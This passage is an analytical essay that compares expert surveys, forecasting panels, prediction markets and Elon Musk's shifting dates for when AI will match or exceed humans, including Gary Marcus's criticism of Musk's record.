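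The forecast date for research mathematics was 2066, later than for HLMI. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error. The same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem in analysis since 1991, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

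The survey's milestone required AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems as well. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that people had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. AI can therefore prove such theorems some forty years early, but it is less clear whether it can choose what to prove. METR's tests of judgement also found models weak in this area.

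By contrast, the experts' forecasts were too early for two tasks that involve handling objects or predicting how they move. Their median date for a 50% chance that a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee was about the end of 2021, but in February 2023 Levermore found no robot that could do it. The experts also gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best players of Angry Birds, a video game that depends on predicting how a tower of blocks will fall, by 2022, and it had not.

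The forecast for assembling any LEGO set from its instructions was a 50% chance by 2026, so it is only now due. Robots have improved a good deal. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. But packing known parts is much more repetitive than building an unfamiliar model from small bricks, so a robot that can pack parts may not be able to assemble a LEGO set.

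The survey asked about truck driving as a whole occupation. The median date for a 50% chance was 2026, and the aggregate forecast was 2027. The American company Aurora began driverless commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. To meet the survey's standard, machines would have to do the job better and more cheaply than human drivers in general, including on worse roads than a Texas motorway and in worse weather than Texas usually has.

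These uneven results matter more for Musk's forecast than the average pace does, because AI beats humans at "everything" only once it beats them at the last remaining task. If that task is manual, a gain of forty years in mathematics does not bring the date any closer.

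## How later forecasts compare, including Musk's own

Since 2017, AI researchers have moved their forecast for when machines will beat people at everything closer to Musk's range, and almost all of that change came in a single year. Musk has since named several other dates, most before 2030. Few of these forecasts concern the same event, so any comparison has to account for differences in the event as well as the year.

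### Six years of little change, then a jump

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 machine learning researchers, who together gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This milestone is easier than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, so these respondents were if anything slightly less optimistic than those of 2016. The team also questioned 49 of the 2016 respondents again. Their 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, further from Musk's range, but with so few people the change could be due to chance.

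Katja Grace's team repeated its survey of experts in 2022 and reported a date of 2059 for HLMI. The team later recomputed this as 2060, after small changes to its code and data cleaning. That is one year earlier than the date from its 2016 survey.

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the results in 2025. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The 50% date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, which is still 76 years after the end of Musk's range. The obvious explanation for the earlier dates is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

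The 2047 date combines two very different answers. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, in 2057. The 2040 date, the last year of Musk's range, is again the better comparison with his forecast. In 2016, the median answer under the same framing was 2056.

With both framings combined, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives a 36% chance by 2040, compared with 27% when the same method is applied to the 2016 survey. The 2023 answers still imply that Musk's forecast is probably too early, but by less than the 2016 answers did.

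The 13-year drop is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 narrower tasks in both years, and the dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. People who had changed their minds about the speed of AI should also have changed their dates for the narrower tasks. Perhaps ChatGPT persuaded them that AI was becoming more general, which would affect their forecast for "every task" more than their forecast for any single one. Or perhaps they had never based the date for "every task" on the dates for individual tasks, which would fit Alexander's suspicion that many of the 2016 answers were improvised.

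The 2023 respondents also repeated their predecessors' mistake about mathematics. They predicted that AI would not prove theorems worthy of top journals until 2045, but it was doing so by 2026. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing or mathematics.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

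- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A system that could not hold a spanner would qualify.

The experts' median date was 2050, but that figure comes with a condition. The institute first asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it did happen, and the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore roughly

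$$0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.20$$

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach $0.50/0.80 = 62.5\%$, which is halfway between the points for 2050 and 2065. The experts' overall 50% date is therefore about 2057. Multiplying the medians of separate answers gives only an approximation, but the correction is too large to ignore.

In 2026, a panel of experts gave a 20% chance by 2039 to a milestone easier than the one Musk forecast. The 2023 survey implies about a 34% chance by the same year of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is harder to reach than the panel's milestone. The two groups have different members, and a product that most of a panel accepts as AGI will arrive later than the first machine with the ability. Still, it is odd that the later forecast gives lower odds to the easier milestone.

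The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The median expert didn't expect AI to reach eight-hour tasks until 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes less than one and a half doublings, or about six months if this measure grows as fast as METR's usual one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less.

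The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives much earlier dates. Its nearest milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo moved the date by which he gives this a 50% chance from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier.

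Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and published a model simple enough to work through by hand. It starts from the "uplift", the number of times faster that software engineers work with AI than without it. If the uplift is $u_0$ now, and the part above 1 doubles every $d$ months, it reaches a target $U$ after

$$t = d \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u_0-1}$$

months. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to 2028. He also mentions a METR study that found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 stretches the wait to 33 months, just one year more.

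This quantifies Musk's 2017 argument that when progress compounds, a big mistake about where things stand today moves the date surprisingly little. But the model covers only software, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time staying at five months. The group's third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, lowered the full model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unforeseen factors. All three forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

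Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has run the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) since January 2020. In late October 2025 the median answer was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. To count, a system must have the physical skill to assemble a complicated model car. That takes much less skill than rewiring a house, which the 2023 survey forecast for 2040.

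The table lists these forecasts by date.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | 50% date | In 2030 to 2040? | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 2060 | No | Counts, but could fall in the missing 10% |
| 2022, researchers | HLMI | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | No | Counts |
| 2023, researchers | HLMI, both framings | 2047 | No | Counts |
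| 2023, researchers | HLMI, fixed-probabilities framing | 2040 | Yes, the last year | Counts |
| 2023, researchers | HLMI, fixed-years framing | 2057 | No | Counts |
| 2023, researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 | No | Counts |
| October 2025, Metaculus | First general AI system announced | 2033 | Yes | One assembly task |
| April to May 2026, expert panel | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | No | Excluded |
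| April to May 2026, superforecasters | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | No | Excluded |
| Early 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | No, earlier | Excluded |
| Early 2026, Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Yes, the first year | Excluded |

Among the forecasts that include all physical work, only one half of the 2023 survey reaches Musk's range. But excluding physical work does not reliably produce an earlier date. The 2026 panel excluded it and still gave a later date than the 2023 researchers.

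In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different dates. The review also misstates a definition itself. It describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, whereas Grace and colleagues asked only whether people could build the machines.

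### Musk's other dates

In November 2014, Musk wrote in a comment on Edge.org, which he soon deleted, that AI was advancing at a pace close to exponential and that there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. In July 2020, he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years.

Musk later tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) responded to that tweet.

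In March 2024 Musk tweeted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In an April interview he based this on the growth of AI hardware, which he said was increasing tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months. He guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and that the "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans in five years. Tenfold growth every nine months for five years would multiply the hardware by more than four million, so he can hardly have meant that the rate would last. The five-year forecast is about the amount of computing, and AI could have more of it than all humans without being able to do everything humans can.

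At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or in 2027. *马斯克语出惊人，自爆多次精神错乱* (松涛, 2026), a Chinese column drawing on his interviews that year, reports that he expected AGI in 2026 and AI to exceed the combined intelligence of humanity around 2031. In July, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported a similar date.

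On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that AI "will be able to do anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He excluded work that requires "shaping atoms". The Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) softened "anything digital" to "nearly all digital work categories" and added examples Musk had not given, such as legal work and design.

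Three weeks later, Musk made a forecast without the exclusion. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, quotes him as writing that AI "will beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. He was replying to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had predicted in 2021 that nearly every branch of science would become a branch of computer science. By "fields", Musk may therefore have meant only sciences, in which case his claim didn't cover work such as plumbing.

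| Date of forecast | Milestone | Year named | In 2030 to 2040? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 (deleted) | Something seriously dangerous happens | 2019, or 2024 at most | No |
| June 2017 | AI beats humans at everything | 2030 to 2040 | The range itself |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Before mid-2025 | No |
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 | No |
| March and April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | No |
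| April 2024 | AI's total computing exceeds that of all humans | About 2029 | No |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 | No |
| 2026 interviews | AI exceeds all humans combined | About 2031 | Yes |
| July 2026 | AI surpasses human intelligence | By about 2031 | Only if it takes until 2030 |
| 31 August 2026 | Anything digital, at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | No |
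| September 2026 | AI beats "all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 | No |

Musk has changed the milestone several times along with the date, so it is hard to tell whether he has replaced his 2017 forecast. His August 2026 tweet and his 2017 one could both be right if AI does all digital work by the end of 2027 and robots need until the 2030s to do the rest. The September version is harder to reconcile with the 2017 tweet, unless he meant only the sciences.

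### Marcus's criticism

Two days after the "anything digital" tweet, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, compared it with Musk's April 2024 forecast. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) argued that Musk had merely pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027 without saying so. He added that Musk's predictions "invariably" miss in the direction that helps his companies' share prices, and that technology reporters seldom ask about Musk's record or motive.

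Mehta writes that Musk's dates have repeatedly moved closer, which is correct for part of the period. Between 2017 and 2024 Musk brought his date forward from the 2030s to 2025, but since then he has moved it back by about two years. In April 2024 his date was about 21 months away, and in August 2026 it was 16 months away. A linear extrapolation would bring that gap to zero in the mid-2030s, inside the range he gave in 2017, but it rests on only two points and is weak evidence.

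Marcus is right that the 2025 date failed. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still expected AGI to be decades away. He is less convincing when he treats the two forecasts as the same. A single counterexample could refute the newer claim, which covers "anything digital" at a superhuman level, but "smarter than any one human" is vague enough to argue about for years. The newer claim is also bolder about computer work and leaves out physical work.

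His evidence that the 2027 date will also fail is mixed. He points out that machines still make things up and do not write Pulitzer-worthy novels. But within two months of his post, OpenAI's models had proved a conjecture that had been open since 1991, so AI's current failure at tasks only the cleverest people can do is not reliable evidence against the date.

The more serious charge is that Musk's errors run in one direction. An unbiased forecaster would sometimes be too late, but both of Musk's dates for 2025 were too early. Two misses are a small sample, but Marcus also cites a decade of overoptimistic predictions about driverless cars. Musk also has more to gain than he did in 2017, because he founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. The commercial explanation fits less well with his response in September 2026, when, according to 松涛, he supported a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive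 that the whole industry slow down. A slowdown would also give Musk a respectable excuse if his dates proved wrong, since he has not said whether they allow for a slowdown.

In 2022 Marcus and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa offered Musk the $500,000 bet against AGI by 2029. In April 2024 Marcus offered $1 million against the end-of-2025 forecast. According to his *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, an investor, Damion Hankejh, then offered to raise it to $10 million. Marcus offered another $1 million against the 2027 date. Musk did not respond to either of the million-dollar offers. Anyone who thinks an event more likely than not should want an even bet on it, so his silence counts slightly against him. But Ingham calls Musk a trillionaire, and a million dollars, about a millionth of such a fortune, would have given him little incentive to accept.

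Forecasters can have good reasons to change a date. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, each time publishing the old date next to the new one and explaining the change. Marcus's complaint is reasonable because Musk neither publishes his old dates with the new ones nor explains the changes, so readers cannot tell whether he has learned anything from a missed forecast.

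Todd offers a rough correction for the optimism of people in Musk's position. He found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, and that expecting what they promised in six months to take six to 18 would have worked well. Applying the same factor of one to three to Musk's 16 months for "anything digital" gives a date between the end of 2027 and August 2030. Todd based his rule on other people's forecasts over a short period, so it may correct too little for Musk's optimism.

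Many forecasters without Musk's record or his companies have also moved to earlier dates since 2022. Sarma and colleagues find this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and the last two now centre on the 2030s. These forecasters watch the same test results and read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It also supports only Musk's 2017 forecast, which was about two decades earlier than the experts' date at the time. Many forecasters have since moved towards that range, but for most of that time Musk himself has predicted earlier dates.
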